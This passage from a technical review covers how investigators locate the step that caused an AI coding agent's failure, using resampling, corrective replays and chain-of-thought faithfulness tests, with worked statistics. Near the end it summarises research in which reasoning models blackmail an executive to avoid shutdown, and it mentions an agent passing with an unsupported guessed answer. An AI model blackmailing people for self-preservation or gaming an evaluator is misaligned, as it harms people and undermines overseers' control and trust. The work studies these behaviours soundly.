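$$\frac{\hat p+\dfrac{z^2}{2K}\;\pm\; z\sqrt{\dfrac{\hat p(1-\hat p)}{K}+\dfrac{z^2}{4K^2}}}{1+\dfrac{z^2}{K}}.$$

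If 2 of 20 continuations pass, the estimate is 10% and the interval runs from 2.8% to 30.1%. Twenty continuations are therefore too few to tell whether redrawing the step almost never helps or helps about 30% of the time.

The step's effect is the difference between this pass rate and the original result, which is 0 for a failed run. Shah computes a second interval for this difference with the *bootstrap*. In its common form, a computer draws 20 results at random from the 20 observed ones, allowing repeats, and calculates their pass rate. It does this thousands of times and reports the range of the middle 95% of the rates.

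### Why harmless steps seem to matter

The main difficulty with the method is the one in Mahale's chain, where resampling an idle step also resampled the later step that mattered. The following invented numbers for the agent's chances of passing illustrate its effect on the Redis case.

| Step | Chance before the step | Chance after it | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Reads the issue | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0 |
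| 2. Opens the loader | 0.60 | 0.55 | 0.05 |
| 3. Makes the false claim | 0.55 | 0.15 | 0.40 |
| 4. Writes the method and the weak test | 0.15 | 0.10 | 0.05 |
| 5. Submits the patch | 0.10 | 0 | 0.10 |

When an investigator redraws a step, the expected pass rate is the chance of passing just before that step. After redrawing step 1, therefore, 60% of the continuations pass, even though that step, reading the issue, did no harm. Redrawing it helps because the agent reaches the loader again and may understand it this time. Redrawing step 3 gives a lower pass rate, 55%, so an investigator who chose the step with the largest effect would blame step 1.

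Shah's solution is the *point of commitment*, the latest step whose effect has a confidence interval that excludes zero. It is the last step where making the decision again still rescues the run. Choosing the latest effect rather than the largest keeps early harmless steps from being selected.

In the Redis case, with enough samples, the rule selects step 5, the submission. Redrawing that step still leads to a pass in 10% of the continuations, perhaps because the agent sometimes runs one more test. The rule correctly identifies the agent's last chance to pass, but the run had already lost most of its chance of passing at step 3. An auditor who wants to find that earlier loss needs a different calculation.

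### Measuring the drop at each step

Let $V_k$ be the chance of passing after step *k*, with $V_0$ as the chance at the start. The drop at step *k* is

$$D_k=V_{k-1}-V_k .$$

The drop at a step compares redrawing the step with keeping it. Later steps are redrawn in both cases, so the effect of redrawing them cancels. For the Redis run, the drops are 0, 0.05, 0.40, 0.05 and 0.10. They add up to 0.60, the agent's chance of passing at the start, because each intermediate chance is added once and subtracted once, and the final chance is 0. Step 3 accounts for two-thirds of the loss. A negative drop means the step improved the agent's chances.

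Measuring a drop takes more data than finding the point of commitment, because the pass rates before and after the step are both estimates. If 11 of 20 continuations pass before step 3 and 3 of 20 pass after it, the drop is 40 percentage points, with an approximate 95% interval from 13 to 67. That is enough to show that step 3 mattered. To distinguish the 5-point drop at step 2 from zero, the investigator would need about 750 continuations from before the step and 750 from after it.

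### How the answer moves with the sample size

The point of commitment depends on how many continuations the investigator runs. The next table shows how often the rule, using the bootstrap interval described above, selects each step for the invented chances.

| Continuations per step | Step 3 | Step 4 | Step 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 56% | 31% | 13% |
| 50 | 1% | 24% | 75% |
| 100 | 0% | 1% | 99% |

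With each of these sample sizes, the interval excludes zero only if at least four continuations pass. With 20 continuations, that rarely happens at step 5, so the rule most often selects step 3. It does so only because the sample is too small to detect the later effects, though an investigator might mistake this for a success. The choice of interval also matters, since for 2 passes in 20, the bootstrap interval starts at zero while the Wilson interval starts at 2.8%. Even one passing continuation proves that the agent could still have passed.

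*Executable Prefix Values for Locating Agent Failures* defines a *point of no return* that is less sensitive to rare rescues. It is the earliest step after which the upper confidence limit on the chance of passing stays below 15%. If none of 24 continuations passes, the limit is 10% and the step qualifies. If one passes, the limit is 19% and it doesn't. In the Redis case, the chance of passing after step 4 is 10%. Step 4 therefore qualifies once the sample is large enough, which takes about 140 continuations if exactly 10% pass. More data moves Shah's point later in the run but moves this one earlier. The weakness of this definition is its arbitrary threshold. At 5%, the point of no return would be step 5.

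Both definitions concern what the agent is likely to do. Naagarajan and Streif (2026), in *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution*, use a stricter definition and count a run as lost only when no sequence of correct actions could still reach the goal. They replayed 596 failed customer-service runs and found that only 66 contained a step that made success impossible. In the other runs, the agent gave up while it could still have succeeded. Coding agents can usually rewrite their files until they submit, so most of their failed runs probably contain no such step either.

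### Applying the calculation to a passing run

For a passing run, the chance of success ends at 1, and the investigator looks for steps that raised it. Suppose the same Redis agent takes the same first two steps but understands the loader at step 3. The chances before the five steps are then 0.60, 0.60, 0.55, 0.95 and 0.98. The changes are 0, −0.05, +0.40, +0.03 and +0.02, which add up to 0.40, the difference between the starting chance and 1.

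The agent secured the pass at step 3, but it was partly lucky, since it would have made the false claim in half of the redraws. If the chance of passing had been 0.98 from the start, no step would deserve much credit and luck would have played little part. If the chance had stayed at 0.10 until the last step, the agent would have passed because of luck at the end, and a team that relied on it for similar tasks would mostly see failures.

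Shah's rule has the same weakness here. Reversed for a passing run, it selects the latest step at which a redraw sometimes makes the run fail. With enough samples, that would be step 5, because 2% of the redraws at that step fail.

Luck affects the outcome of some tasks but not others. In the coding study described below, the stronger of two agents attempted each of 150 tasks eight times. It passed 77 tasks every time and 28 never, so for most tasks one run gave the same result as the other seven. Even so, Bjarnason and colleagues found that a benchmark score based on one run per task varied by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points, depending on which run they used.

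An agent that skips untested behaviour in every redraw also has a pass probability of 1, so the investigator has to run additional tests on the continuations to find the step that made the code deserve to pass.

### What the synthetic test shows

Shah tested single-step resampling on an artificial three-step model in which the middle step decides the outcome. The method found the middle step, and redrawing the step after it had no significant effect. This confirms that the rule works when one decision completely fixes the outcome. The Redis example is harder because the agent has a small chance of recovering until the end.

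The paper contains no coding experiment, and its demonstrations use simulated tools. Its other validation is also synthetic and tests an estimator that uses Shapley values to divide responsibility among interacting steps. In *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual*, Pakhomov and Nijkamp (2026) point out that Shah proposes an action-match rate for checking replays but reports no value for it. In their survey *Cost-Utility Alignment in LLM Agent Trajectories*, Liu and Li (2026) count Causal Agent Replay among the methods that come closest to measuring a single event's contribution.

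Confidence intervals don't account for errors in the restored state, so hundreds of continuations from a wrongly restored state can give a precise estimate of the wrong quantity. Pakhomov and Nijkamp restored 24 states of a simulated environment whose tools fail at random, making five copies of each. The copies of each state always matched one another, but they behaved differently from the original run in 9 of the 24 states when tools failed 5% of the time, and in 20 when tools failed 20% of the time. The snapshots had left out the position of the random-number generator, and once the researchers saved it, all the copies matched the original. The final scores were the same throughout, so the error would not have changed a verdict here.

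### Resampling real coding runs

*Executable Prefix Values for Locating Agent Failures* (October 2026) provides the test that Shah's paper lacks. The main agent was Qwen3.6-27B running in mini-swe-agent, a small scaffold, with a limit of 100 steps. The researchers chose tasks from SWE-bench Verified that the agent had passed in two to six of its eight attempts, because on the others it either fails almost regardless of what it does or rarely fails. This left 21 of the 150 tasks, with 47 failed runs that the researchers could restore exactly.

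For each run, they estimated the chance of success in stages:

1. They ran eight continuations from the start, from every fifth step up to step 50, and from every tenth step after that.
2. Where the pass rate fell by at least 25 points between two neighbouring points, they tested steps in between until they had narrowed the drop to a single step.
3. They increased the sample on both sides of the largest drop to 32 continuations.
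4. They ran up to 24 continuations from later steps to establish the point of no return.

One run needed 331 continuations on average, of which 55 served only to test language-model judges.

In 17 of the 47 runs, a single drop made up at least half of the total loss. In one of these, a run on the plotting library Matplotlib, 9 of 32 continuations passed after step 5, when the agent had read the right class. At step 6 the agent decided that another class must handle the spacing problem and searched for that class, and after this none of 32 passed. As in the Redis case, the drop came from a wrong belief, not from the search itself, and it happened well before the agent changed any code.

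In the other 30 runs, the chance of passing fell gradually. In one run on SymPy, 6 of 8 continuations passed after step 5. The pass rate then fell over about twenty steps while the agent pursued a wrong theory about the function `cancel`. It was almost zero by step 28, but the agent didn't apply its wrong fix until step 34.

The largest drop usually came early, at a median of 28% of the way through the run. In 35 of the 47 runs, it came no later than the agent's first edit. Of the steps with the largest drop, 81% only read something, slightly more than the 75% among all steps. A weaker agent, built on Qwen3.5-9B, showed a similar pattern in 60 failed runs, but its results are less reliable because 58% of its continuations ran out of steps.

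The step limit affects the main results too. A continuation from step 60 has only 40 steps left, and 31% of the main agent's continuations used all their remaining steps. When the researchers gave ten of the runs a full 100 steps from each point, the largest drop stayed within three steps of its earlier position in only six of them. Some late drops therefore result from having fewer steps left rather than from a bad decision.

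Even with this much computation, resampling seldom identifies a single step reliably. The researchers simulated the procedure repeatedly, treating their fitted curves as the truth. It found the step with the largest drop in 28% of the simulations and came within three steps of it in 47%. They could establish the point of no return more easily, and obtained one for all 47 runs. Resampling can therefore often show an auditor which part of a run to examine, but not which exact step to blame.

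The study also tested shortlists that language models produce from transcripts. Four judges named 162 steps as the first mistake, and at 107 of these the measured chance of success did not fall. Many of those 107 steps may still have done some harm, because the check used as few as 16 continuations on each side, which can detect a drop of about 30 percentage points but not one of 5 or 10. Even so, resampling only the steps that a judge suggests is risky. The first stage of the study's procedure doesn't depend on a judge. It samples eight continuations at each regularly spaced step, which takes about 111 continuations per run.

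There is some evidence that the curves are useful in practice. The researchers looked for the first step at which starting over with only the remaining steps seemed at least 10 percentage points more likely to succeed than carrying on. They found such a step in 30 runs and restarted the agent eight times for each of those runs. Of the 240 new runs, 39% passed, compared with an estimated 26% if the agent had carried on.

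Two training methods use the same idea on coding agents. *Rollout Pass-Rate Control* (2026) resumes earlier runs partway through to adjust how hard a task is. Repeating more of a passing run raises the pass rate, and repeating more of a failing one lowers it. Li and colleagues' method samples one alternative continuation at each of up to four steps per run, and rewards the original step by the difference between the two verdicts. One pair of verdicts is weak evidence about a particular step, but across 24,000 runs the signal was good enough to raise the share of SWE-bench Verified tasks solved to 41.7%, compared with 36.7% for ordinary training that took the same time.

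### Errors the model makes every time

Resampling cannot find a mistake that the model always repeats. Suppose the Redis agent makes the false claim in every redraw. Its chance of passing is then about 0.15 both before and after step 3, so the drop is zero, even though a true claim would have raised the chance to 0.95. The curve is low from the start and no step stands out, so resampling can't distinguish this case from a task that is too hard for the model.

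Agents often fail the same task on almost every attempt. In the coding study, the stronger agent passed 36 of the 150 tasks at most once in eight attempts, and the researchers excluded these because its chance of success was already too low to fall much further. The weaker agent failed 65 tasks every time. Repeated failures are also common in web tasks. *Repair or Resample?* tried three ways of rerunning a failed task from the start, two of which gave the agents feedback on their failed answer. At temperature zero, none of them repaired more than 6.9% of 536 failures within three attempts.

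How often a failed run recovers by chance varies widely between settings. *MASIF* (2026) replayed failed runs of multi-agent systems without changing any step. In one math setup, 42.1% of the failures became successes, and correcting the suspect step brought no clear further benefit.

*ReplayRCA* shows the opposite case with 62 failures from simulated office work, selected because the agents kept failing in the same situation. When the agents continued from their own original action, they succeeded only 3.5% of the time on average, so resampling would have found almost nothing in these runs. But when the best of 13 models could replace one action, the success rate was 51.3 percentage points higher than with the placebo. Many of the failures therefore depended on a single decision that the agents rarely or never corrected by themselves.

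## Correcting a suspect step and running the rest again

Correcting a suspect step can expose a mistake that resampling misses because the model repeats it in every new sample. The investigator writes a better version of the step, swaps it in and lets the agent finish the run. If the new patch passes, the original step may have caused the failure. But the agent may also have passed by luck, or because the correction revealed too much of the solution.

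### Replacing the step

According to *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026), the new step must not overwrite the old one, because the original run is still evidence. The new step's record should name the step it replaces and the replay that created it.

Some methods rewrite the step itself, while others add a message telling the agent what went wrong. The two can have different effects. Pakhomov and Nijkamp cite an experiment on mathematics and logic problems in which wrong claims from a model's own reasoning were presented, word for word, as coming from a user, a tool or a memory. The rate at which models openly corrected the claims rose by 23 to 93 percentage points. If a correction arrives as a user's message, the comparison runs should therefore contain a user's message too.

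The files have to match the corrected history. If the investigator corrected the Redis claim but kept the files from after step 4, the agent would find a `validate` method that nothing in its history explains. Pakhomov and Nijkamp warn against such combinations, which normal runs would not produce. Investigators can also correct the files on purpose. ChainSWE, a benchmark that Pakhomov and Nijkamp cite, has coding agents fix several bugs in the same project. The agents fixed 58.9% of the bugs when each fix started from a correct repository, but 36.5% when they built on their own earlier work.

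### CausalFlow: three corrections for every step

Bonagiri, Borkar and colleagues (2026), in *CausalFlow*, test every step of a failed run except the last. For each step, a language model receives the earlier steps, the step itself and information about the failure, and proposes three small corrections. Let $V$ be 1 if a run succeeds and 0 if it fails, and let $\tau[i\leftarrow s_i'^{(k)}]$ be the run τ with proposal *k* in place of step *i*. The *causal responsibility score* of the step is

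$$\mathrm{CRS}(s_i)=\max_{k\in\{1,2,3\}} V\big(\tau[i\leftarrow s_i'^{(k)}]\big).$$

A step scores 1 if any of its three corrections makes the failed run pass, so a step with one successful correction scores the same as a step with three.

If several corrections work, CausalFlow keeps the one that changes the step least. It measures this with

$$\text{Minimality}=\frac{m}{L}\left(1-\frac{|x|-|y|}{2L}\right),$$

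where |*x*| and |*y*| are the numbers of tokens in the original and the corrected step, *L* is the larger of the two, and *m* counts the positions at which both have the same token. An unchanged step scores 1. The measure is sensitive to position. If each word counts as one token, changing "The loader calls validate on nested settings" to "The loader skips validate on nested settings" gives a score of 0.86. Inserting "never" before "calls" gives only 0.27, because every later word moves by one place. The formula as printed also gives longer corrections a small bonus, although the paper describes a length penalty. These quirks rarely affect which correction wins. When a step had several successful corrections, a more conventional measure, edit distance, picked the same one 88% of the time.

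| Benchmark | Failed runs | Repaired | How the new outcome was established |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 330 | 173 (52.4%) | Prediction by a language model |
| MBPP (short Python programs) | 488 | 201 (41.2%) | Running the tests |
| SealQA Hard (web research) | 146 | 32 (21.9%) | Prediction by a language model |
| MedBrowseComp (medical web research) | 335 | 149 (44.5%) | Prediction by a language model |
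| Total | 1,299 | 555 (42.7%) | |

Bonagiri and colleagues re-executed only the MBPP repairs. For the other 354 of the 555 repairs, a language model judged how the changed run would have ended. (One passage in the appendix counts GSM8K among the executed benchmarks, but the main text and two other passages contradict it.) *When Failures Propagate* (2026), a study of search agents, points out that an edited transcript cannot show whether the agent would have recovered from a fault. Bonagiri and colleagues checked 30 repairs by hand from each of the two web benchmarks. Excluding unclear cases, they confirmed 90.9% on SealQA Hard and 86.2% on MedBrowseComp. They report no such check for GSM8K, which has the most predicted repairs.

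The paper's MBPP counts are inconsistent. It lists 947 tasks, but its 523 passes and 488 failures add up to 1,011. The total would still not match if 947 were a typo for 974, the benchmark's actual size. The 41.2% is 201 divided by 488, so it would change if 488 is wrong.

On MBPP, CausalFlow repaired far fewer failures than Self-Refine, a simpler method in which a model criticizes and rewrites its own answer, which repaired 80.3%. Self-Refine made larger edits, with an average minimality of 0.68 compared with 0.82 for CausalFlow, so it is less useful for finding the mistake but better for someone who only wants working code. Causes are also easier to find on MBPP than in repository work. An MBPP run consists of some reasoning, one request for code, the code and a test, whereas an agent working on a repository may take 70 steps and edit several files.

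### DoVer: testing a diagnosis

DoVer (short for "do, then verify"), the system by Ma and colleagues, uses a language model to divide the log of a failed multi-agent run into attempts, with a new attempt wherever the agents make a new plan. For each attempt, the model names a suspect step, gives a reason, and rewrites either the plan or an instruction from the coordinating agent. The system then restores the checkpoint at that step and runs the rest three times.

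Ma and colleagues divide runs this way because each attempt can contain its own decisive error. They reviewed 29 runs from Who&When and considered the labelled step uncertain in 14, nine of which contained several attempts.

The three continuations decide the fate of the diagnosis:

- **Confirmed.** At least two succeed.
- **Partly confirmed.** Fewer than two succeed, but in at least two the agents follow the new instruction and get noticeably further, by more than 20% of the task's milestones.
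- **Refuted.** Fewer than two succeed, and in at least two the agents follow the instruction without getting noticeably further.
- **Inconclusive.** Anything else, most often because the agents did not follow the instruction.

A language model judges whether the agents followed the instruction and how far they got. The web tasks below ran on the multi-agent system Magentic-One, and the mathematics tasks ran on a system built with the AG2 framework. In both systems, GPT-4o powered the agents and wrote the interventions.

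| Tasks | Interventions | Runs rescued | Confirmed | Partly confirmed | Refuted | Inconclusive |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AssistantBench (web) | 72 | 17.6% | 15.3% | 4.2% | 13.9% | 66.7% |
| GAIA, all levels (web) | 99 | 17.6% | 16.2% | 5.1% | 21.2% | 57.6% |
| GAIA, easiest level (web) | 63 | 27.5% | 34.9% | 12.7% | 23.8% | 28.6% |
| GSMPlus (mathematics) | 198 | 49.0% | – | – | – | – |

Across the three sets of web tasks, the replays confirmed 49 of 234 diagnoses and refuted 46. More than half were inconclusive, even though the system had checkpoints and ran every intervention three times. Ma and colleagues also found that several interventions could each make the same failed run succeed, so a confirmed diagnosis may be only one of several possible answers. None of these experiments involved repository-level coding.

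### REFLECT: revising the diagnosis

*REFLECT* (Lin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses the replay to improve the diagnosis. A model identifies a suspect step, and a replay tests a correction written for that diagnosis. If the outcome changes, the model receives the failed and successful runs as evidence and identifies the step again.

In the Redis case, for example, the model might first identify the weak test at step 4 as the cause. Correcting that step so that the agent tests through the loader would probably lead to code that passes, because the better test would fail and the agent would discover that the loader never calls its method. With this evidence, the model could change its diagnosis to the false claim at step 3.

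Lin and colleagues report that on all four of their multi-step reasoning benchmarks, REFLECT located errors more accurately than other methods using the same diagnosing model. The gains were largest on runs with structured tool use. According to Pakhomov and Nijkamp, the method adds its correction as a message and replays the agent at temperature zero. Its two kinds of control, a placebo message and a correction at the wrong step, ran at a temperature of 0.2, which makes the comparison less exact. The paper does not measure how faithfully its replays restore the original state.

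### When a lucky re-run looks like a repair

As with resampling, a corrected run can pass by luck, because the agent makes all its later decisions again. Suppose an untouched re-run from a harmless step passes 30% of the time. If the investigator tries three useless corrections there, at least one run passes with probability

$$1-0.7^3=65.7\%.$$

If one success in three reruns were enough to blame a step, the investigator would blame this harmless step about two times in three. In a run with five such steps, the investigator would blame about three of them on average.

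| Chance that an untouched re-run passes | At least one of three passes | At least two of three pass |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 14.3% | 0.7% |
| 10% | 27.1% | 2.8% |
| 30% | 65.7% | 21.6% |
| 50% | 87.5% | 50.0% |

DoVer's rule of two successes in three is much safer, but it still gives a false confirmation more than a fifth of the time when the agent has a 30% chance of recovering without help. The right rule therefore depends on that chance, which varies widely between settings.

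CausalFlow accepts one success in three proposals, but the 65.7% figure does not apply to it directly, because that figure assumes the agent redraws its later decisions. On MBPP, if the correction replaces the code, only the tests remain to be run, and they are deterministic. A proposal can still pass by luck, because each one is a new attempt to write the function. If the correction replaces the reasoning before the code, the model has to write new code, which can also pass by luck. On the other three benchmarks, the agent does not continue after the correction. A model predicts the outcome instead, so the main risk is that it wrongly predicts success for one of the three proposals.

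CausalFlow's reported precision suggests that its successful corrections may not always work when repeated. Bonagiri and colleagues define the precision of their score as the share of flagged steps for which some correction changes the outcome. CausalFlow flags a step only when it has found such a correction, so the precision should be 100%, but they report 84% on MBPP and 68% to 78% on the other benchmarks. They do not explain the gap, which could arise if a second round of corrections failed on some of the flagged steps.

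The remedy is to add a placebo group, as in *ReplayRCA*, and run equal numbers of continuations with and without the correction. If 14 of 20 runs pass with the correction and 6 of 20 pass without it, the difference is 40 percentage points, with an approximate 95% confidence interval from 12 to 68. Three runs per group are too few. If the correction has no effect and three of the six runs pass, all three will be in the corrected group by chance one time in 20. The investigator needs about 42 runs in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in the pass rate from 30% to 60%.

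An investigator who tries several corrections and keeps the best one should test it again on new continuations. Its first success was the reason for choosing it, so counting that success again would exaggerate the effect.

*Repair or Resample?* compared a targeted correction with two controls on its 536 failed web runs. For the targeted correction, a detector chose a step that showed a symptom, such as repeated work without progress, and the agent received an instruction based on that symptom. A single correction per run rescued 20.15% of the runs, compared with 3.73% for an intervention at a random step and 1.31% for one at the last step. Luck therefore explains only a small part of the 20.15%. But the control interventions had no symptom to base an instruction on, so the gap reflects both the choice of step and the quality of the advice. To separate the two, the investigator has to give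 equally good advice at a different step, as REFLECT's wrong-step control is meant to do.

A lucky re-run can also pass without fixing anything. One of these failed runs had to find how often it snowed in Chicago on New Year's Eve between 2014 and 2023, but the agents could not extract the weather records. An unguided re-run produced the answer 30%, with a note that the figure relied on general historical patterns, and the evaluator accepted it. Anyone investigating a coding run should therefore read the new patch as well as the verdict. In the Redis case, the new patch should make the loader reject invalid settings.

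To find the step that secured a pass, an investigator can replace a good step with a worse one and see whether the run now fails. But the run might have failed by chance even without the replacement. *Repair or Resample?* repeated 54 successful runs three times each from the start, with no changes, and 85 of the 162 attempts failed. In a system that unstable, a failure after the replacement means little unless the investigator also repeats the run unchanged for comparison.

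### Corrections that contain the answer

Equal numbers of re-runs guard against luck, but not against a correction that helps too much. Any of these three corrections to the Redis run could lead to a pass, but the pass would mean something different in each case.

| Correction | What it gives the agent | What a rescue would show |
|---|---|---|
| "Check which settings the loader validates" | A reminder | The agent could have found the mistake itself |
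| "The loader validates only top-level sections" | A fact it could have read at step 2 | Understanding the loader would have been enough |
| "Call the Redis check from the `cache` section" | The design of the fix | The agent can carry out someone else's solution |

The third correction would probably also work at step 1, which contained no mistake. Even the second could, since the agent would know the fact before it needed it. A rescue shows that changing the step changes the outcome. To call the step a mistake, the investigator must also show that it was wrong, in this case by comparing the claim with the loader's source code.

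CausalFlow's prompt for writing corrections includes the correct final answer, with an instruction not to use it directly, so a correction may still succeed by relying on the answer. When Bonagiri and colleagues removed the answer, the share of successful corrections fell from 62.6% to 41.4% on SealQA Hard, though that comparison covered only 21 runs, and from 64.7% to 58.7% on MedBrowseComp. The share barely changed on GSM8K and rose from 54.3% to 60.6% on MBPP, so the code repairs do not seem to depend on the answer. *When Failures Propagate* also compares methods that repair a run to locate its fault, and these receive the reference answer too.

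Test output can reveal the solution as well. CausalFlow's prompt includes the logs of the failed execution, and on MBPP the agent's code runs against the same official tests that later judge the repair. On a benchmark with hidden tests, an error message may contain a function name or an expected value that the agent couldn't have known. Requiring small edits doesn't prevent a repair from copying the solution. In a mathematics problem, replacing one wrong number with the final answer changes a single token and gets a high minimality score.

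A fair correction uses only information the agent had at the suspect step, and only as much as is needed to remove the error. Someone who didn't write the correction can check this by comparing the correction with the transcript up to that step. Another useful test is to make the same correction at an earlier, harmless step. If it works equally well there, its success at the later step is no reason to blame that step over the earlier one.

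### When the correction fails

A failed correction is weaker evidence than a successful one. If the agent followed the correction and still failed in many continuations, the investigator can conclude only that this correction, at this step, is rarely enough to make the run pass. Three failures are too few to conclude this, because a correction that works half the time has a 12.5% chance of failing three times in a row.

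A rerun may fail because the correction was poor, even if the diagnosis was right. When Ma and colleagues had the small model Qwen3-8B diagnose failures and write corrections, it rescued 11.3% of runs. Adding three worked examples to the prompt for writing corrections raised this to 14.3%, so some of the earlier rescue attempts probably failed because of badly written corrections rather than wrong diagnoses. CausalFlow has the same limitation, since it gives a step a score of 0 whenever the model can't produce a good replacement.

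A step may also be at fault even when the diagnosis of it is refuted. In one of DoVer's web tasks, the agents had to find the scheduled arrival time of a train. The diagnosis was that the browsing agent had failed to find a data file, and the correction was an instruction to open it. The agent did so, but it had already opened the file in the original run, and the new run failed too. Failing to find the file therefore doesn't explain the original failure, but another mistake at the same step, such as misreading the file, still could.

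When a good correction to code fails, the reason is often a second defect. This was the case when Wang and colleagues corrected faulty claims one at a time. An investigator who looked only at the verdict would have dismissed at least 82 of their corrections that had fixed a real defect. The investigator can avoid this by judging each correction by the failing test it should fix.

Sometimes the agent can't carry out the correction. In another DoVer run, the browsing agent was told to jump to the bottom of a web page, but it had no tool for this and scrolled down only one screen. After Ma and colleagues added the missing tool and improved PDF handling, DoVer's interventions solved three cases that had been inconclusive.

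## Testing whether the agent's stated reasoning caused the defect

A false sentence in an agent's chain of thought may not have affected the code, though an investigator who corrects it to test the code assumes that it did. A language model can act on information it never mentions, and it can write a reason for a choice it would have made anyway. A chain of thought is *faithful* if it reflects what drove the model's behaviour. In the Redis case, the agent might have misplaced its check out of habit and given the claim about the loader only as an explanation.

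### Swapping and editing the reasoning

One test is to give an agent reasoning written for a different situation and see what it does. *Computation, Not Memory* (2026) describes this test on two small Qwen models that had to decide which log files to move. The researchers built pairs of histories that differed only in whether one file was locked. When Qwen3-8B wrote its own reasoning, it moved the file in 45 of 114 pairs if the file was unlocked, and never if it was locked. When the researchers gave it the locked history with the reasoning it had written for the unlocked one, it moved the locked file in 43 pairs. Qwen3.5-9B did the same in 41 of 104 pairs. The models therefore mostly followed the reasoning, even though the history contradicted it.

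Models follow reasoning less reliably when it comes from another source. In *RFEval*, Han, Lee and Do (2026) inserted a passage of plausible but flawed reasoning, written by OpenAI's o3, at the start of a model's chain of thought and let the model continue. They counted the result as faithful if the passage changed the conclusion of the reasoning or the answer, and if the model explained any change of position. Across twelve open models and seven kinds of task, 49.7% of the results were unfaithful. Code generation had the lowest share of faithful results, at 24.2%. The most common fault was an unexplained change of position, such as leaving the flawed reasoning uncorrected and then writing code that silently corrected it.

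Those were short programming problems, and another model had written the error, so the low score for code is only weak evidence about how often an agent's own false claims affect its patches. It does show that code can depart from the text above it without notice. Training also seems to affect faithfulness. Han and colleagues compared models before and after reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for correct results, and found that the faithful share fell from 60.1% to 46.3% for MiMo-7B and from 61.4% to 50.9% for Olmo-3-7B.

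Even when an agent's stated reasoning influences its actions, the truth of its claims may matter little. In a simulated grid world, *The belief-action gap in language model agents* (2026) found that edits to the reasoning text strongly redirected an agent's preferred action. But when the agent changed its preferred action without such edits, changes in the correctness of its stated beliefs explained only a small fraction of the revisions. So when a false claim appears next to a bad action, the investigator still has to test whether the claim caused the action.

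### Thought Anchors: redrawing one sentence

Bogdan, Macar and colleagues (2025), in *Thought Anchors*, developed a test for single sentences. It resembles resampling a step, but on a finer scale:

1. Cut the chain of thought just before sentence $S_i$ and let the model finish 100 times.
2. Cut it just after $S_i$ and again let the model finish 100 times.
3. From the continuations in step 1, keep only those whose new first sentence, $T_i$, differs in meaning from $S_i$.
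4. Compare the final answers of the two groups.

The filter in step 3 is necessary because the model often writes nearly the same sentence again, and such a redraw says little about whether the sentence mattered. A program converts each sentence into a list of numbers, called an embedding, and treats two sentences as different if their similarity is below the median for the dataset. The importance of the sentence is then

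$$\text{importance}(S_i)=D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big[\,p(A'_{S_i}\mid T_i\not\approx S_i)\;\|\;p(A_{S_i})\,\big],$$

where $A_{S_i}$ is the final answer when the sentence is kept and $A'_{S_i}$ the answer when the model redraws it. The Kullback-Leibler divergence, $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$, is zero if the two distributions of answers are identical and grows as they move apart. Suppose the model answers correctly 80% of the time with the sentence and 50% of the time with a different one. Using natural logarithms, the importance is

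$$0.5\ln\frac{0.5}{0.8}+0.5\ln\frac{0.5}{0.2}\approx 0.22.$$

In their main experiment, Bogdan and colleagues tested the reasoning model DeepSeek R1-Distill Qwen-14B on ten difficult mathematics problems that it solved 25% to 75% of the time. They analysed one correct and one incorrect solution to each problem, averaging 144 sentences per solution. Sentences that set out a plan, expressed doubt or returned to an earlier point mattered more than those that recalled facts or carried out calculations.

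A method that uses less compute gave a different result. When the researchers interrupted the model after each sentence and made it answer immediately, the calculations seemed to matter most. But an earlier plan may already have determined which calculation the model would do. Letting the model continue includes the plan's effect in the measurement, because a different plan leads to different calculations.

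The similarity filter could mishandle claims about code. An embedding can place "the loader checks nested settings" very close to "the loader does not check nested settings", so the filter might discard the redraws an investigator needs. For a checkable claim, sorting the redraws by whether they make the same false statement would be safer.

### Thought Branches: ideas that come back

A model may also drop a sentence and express the same idea a few lines later. The redraw then seems to have no effect, because the idea is present in both groups. In *Thought Branches*, Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025) deal with this by repeating the intervention. They redraw the sentence, look for its closest match in the new text and, if the match is close enough, redraw from there. A sentence's *resilience* is the number of rounds it takes before the idea stops reappearing. They then measure the sentence's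 importance using only continuations that don't contain the idea at all.

They applied this to a scenario in which an AI assistant learns from company emails that an executive is about to shut it down and is having an affair. For each of four reasoning models, they took 20 chains of thought that ended in blackmail and generated 100 continuations per sentence. Statements about self-preservation, such as "My primary goal is survival", disappeared after about one to four rounds, and removing them hardly changed what the models did, even though they looked like an obvious motive. The divergence was 0.001 to 0.003, equivalent to a shift of 2 to 4 percentage points in a two-way choice near 50%. Sentences that formed a plan had more influence. The simpler measure, which allowed ideas to return, had shown little difference between the kinds of sentence.

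Macar and colleagues also tried to discourage blackmail or whistleblowing by inserting sentences into models' reasoning, the kind of edit an investigator would be most tempted to make. The sentences expressed doubt, ethical concerns or an alternative, and were either handwritten, taken from other models, or taken from the same model in a different context. The effects of all three kinds were unstable and clustered near zero. The researchers then regenerated the text until the model itself produced a sentence with the desired meaning. These sentences had much larger effects, and for some targets they eliminated the behaviour. In the blackmail scenario, the models' reasoning continued as if the sentence were absent after 24.5% to 27.6% of the inserted sentences, compared with 11.4% of those the models had produced themselves.

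This helps to explain why the models in *Computation, Not Memory* followed swapped reasoning so readily, because the same model had written it for an almost identical history. A handwritten correction to the chain of thought may therefore leave the defect in place because the model ignores the correction, even if the original claim caused the defect. Resampling the reasoning until the model makes the true statement by itself is more reliable, but this works only if the model eventually does so.

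Neither study involved coding agents. Their chains of thought ended in a short answer or an email, whereas an agent's run ends in a patch after dozens of tool calls. Testing a coding run would also take far more computation. Runs in the faulty-claims study contain about 24,800 tokens of reasoning on average, or some 850 sentences if the sentences are as long as those in the mathematics experiment. Redrawing each sentence 100 times would take 85,000 continuations for an average run, each with its own tool calls and tests. An investigator therefore has to choose a few sentences to redraw.

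### Finding the false claims in 400 coding runs

*From Faulty Claims to Incorrect Patches* (Wang et al., October 2026) is a large-scale attempt to test whether coding agents' stated reasoning causes defects in their code. Wang and colleagues ran four open-weight models in mini-swe-agent on the same 100 SWE-bench Pro tasks. Of the 400 runs, 212 passed and 188 failed.

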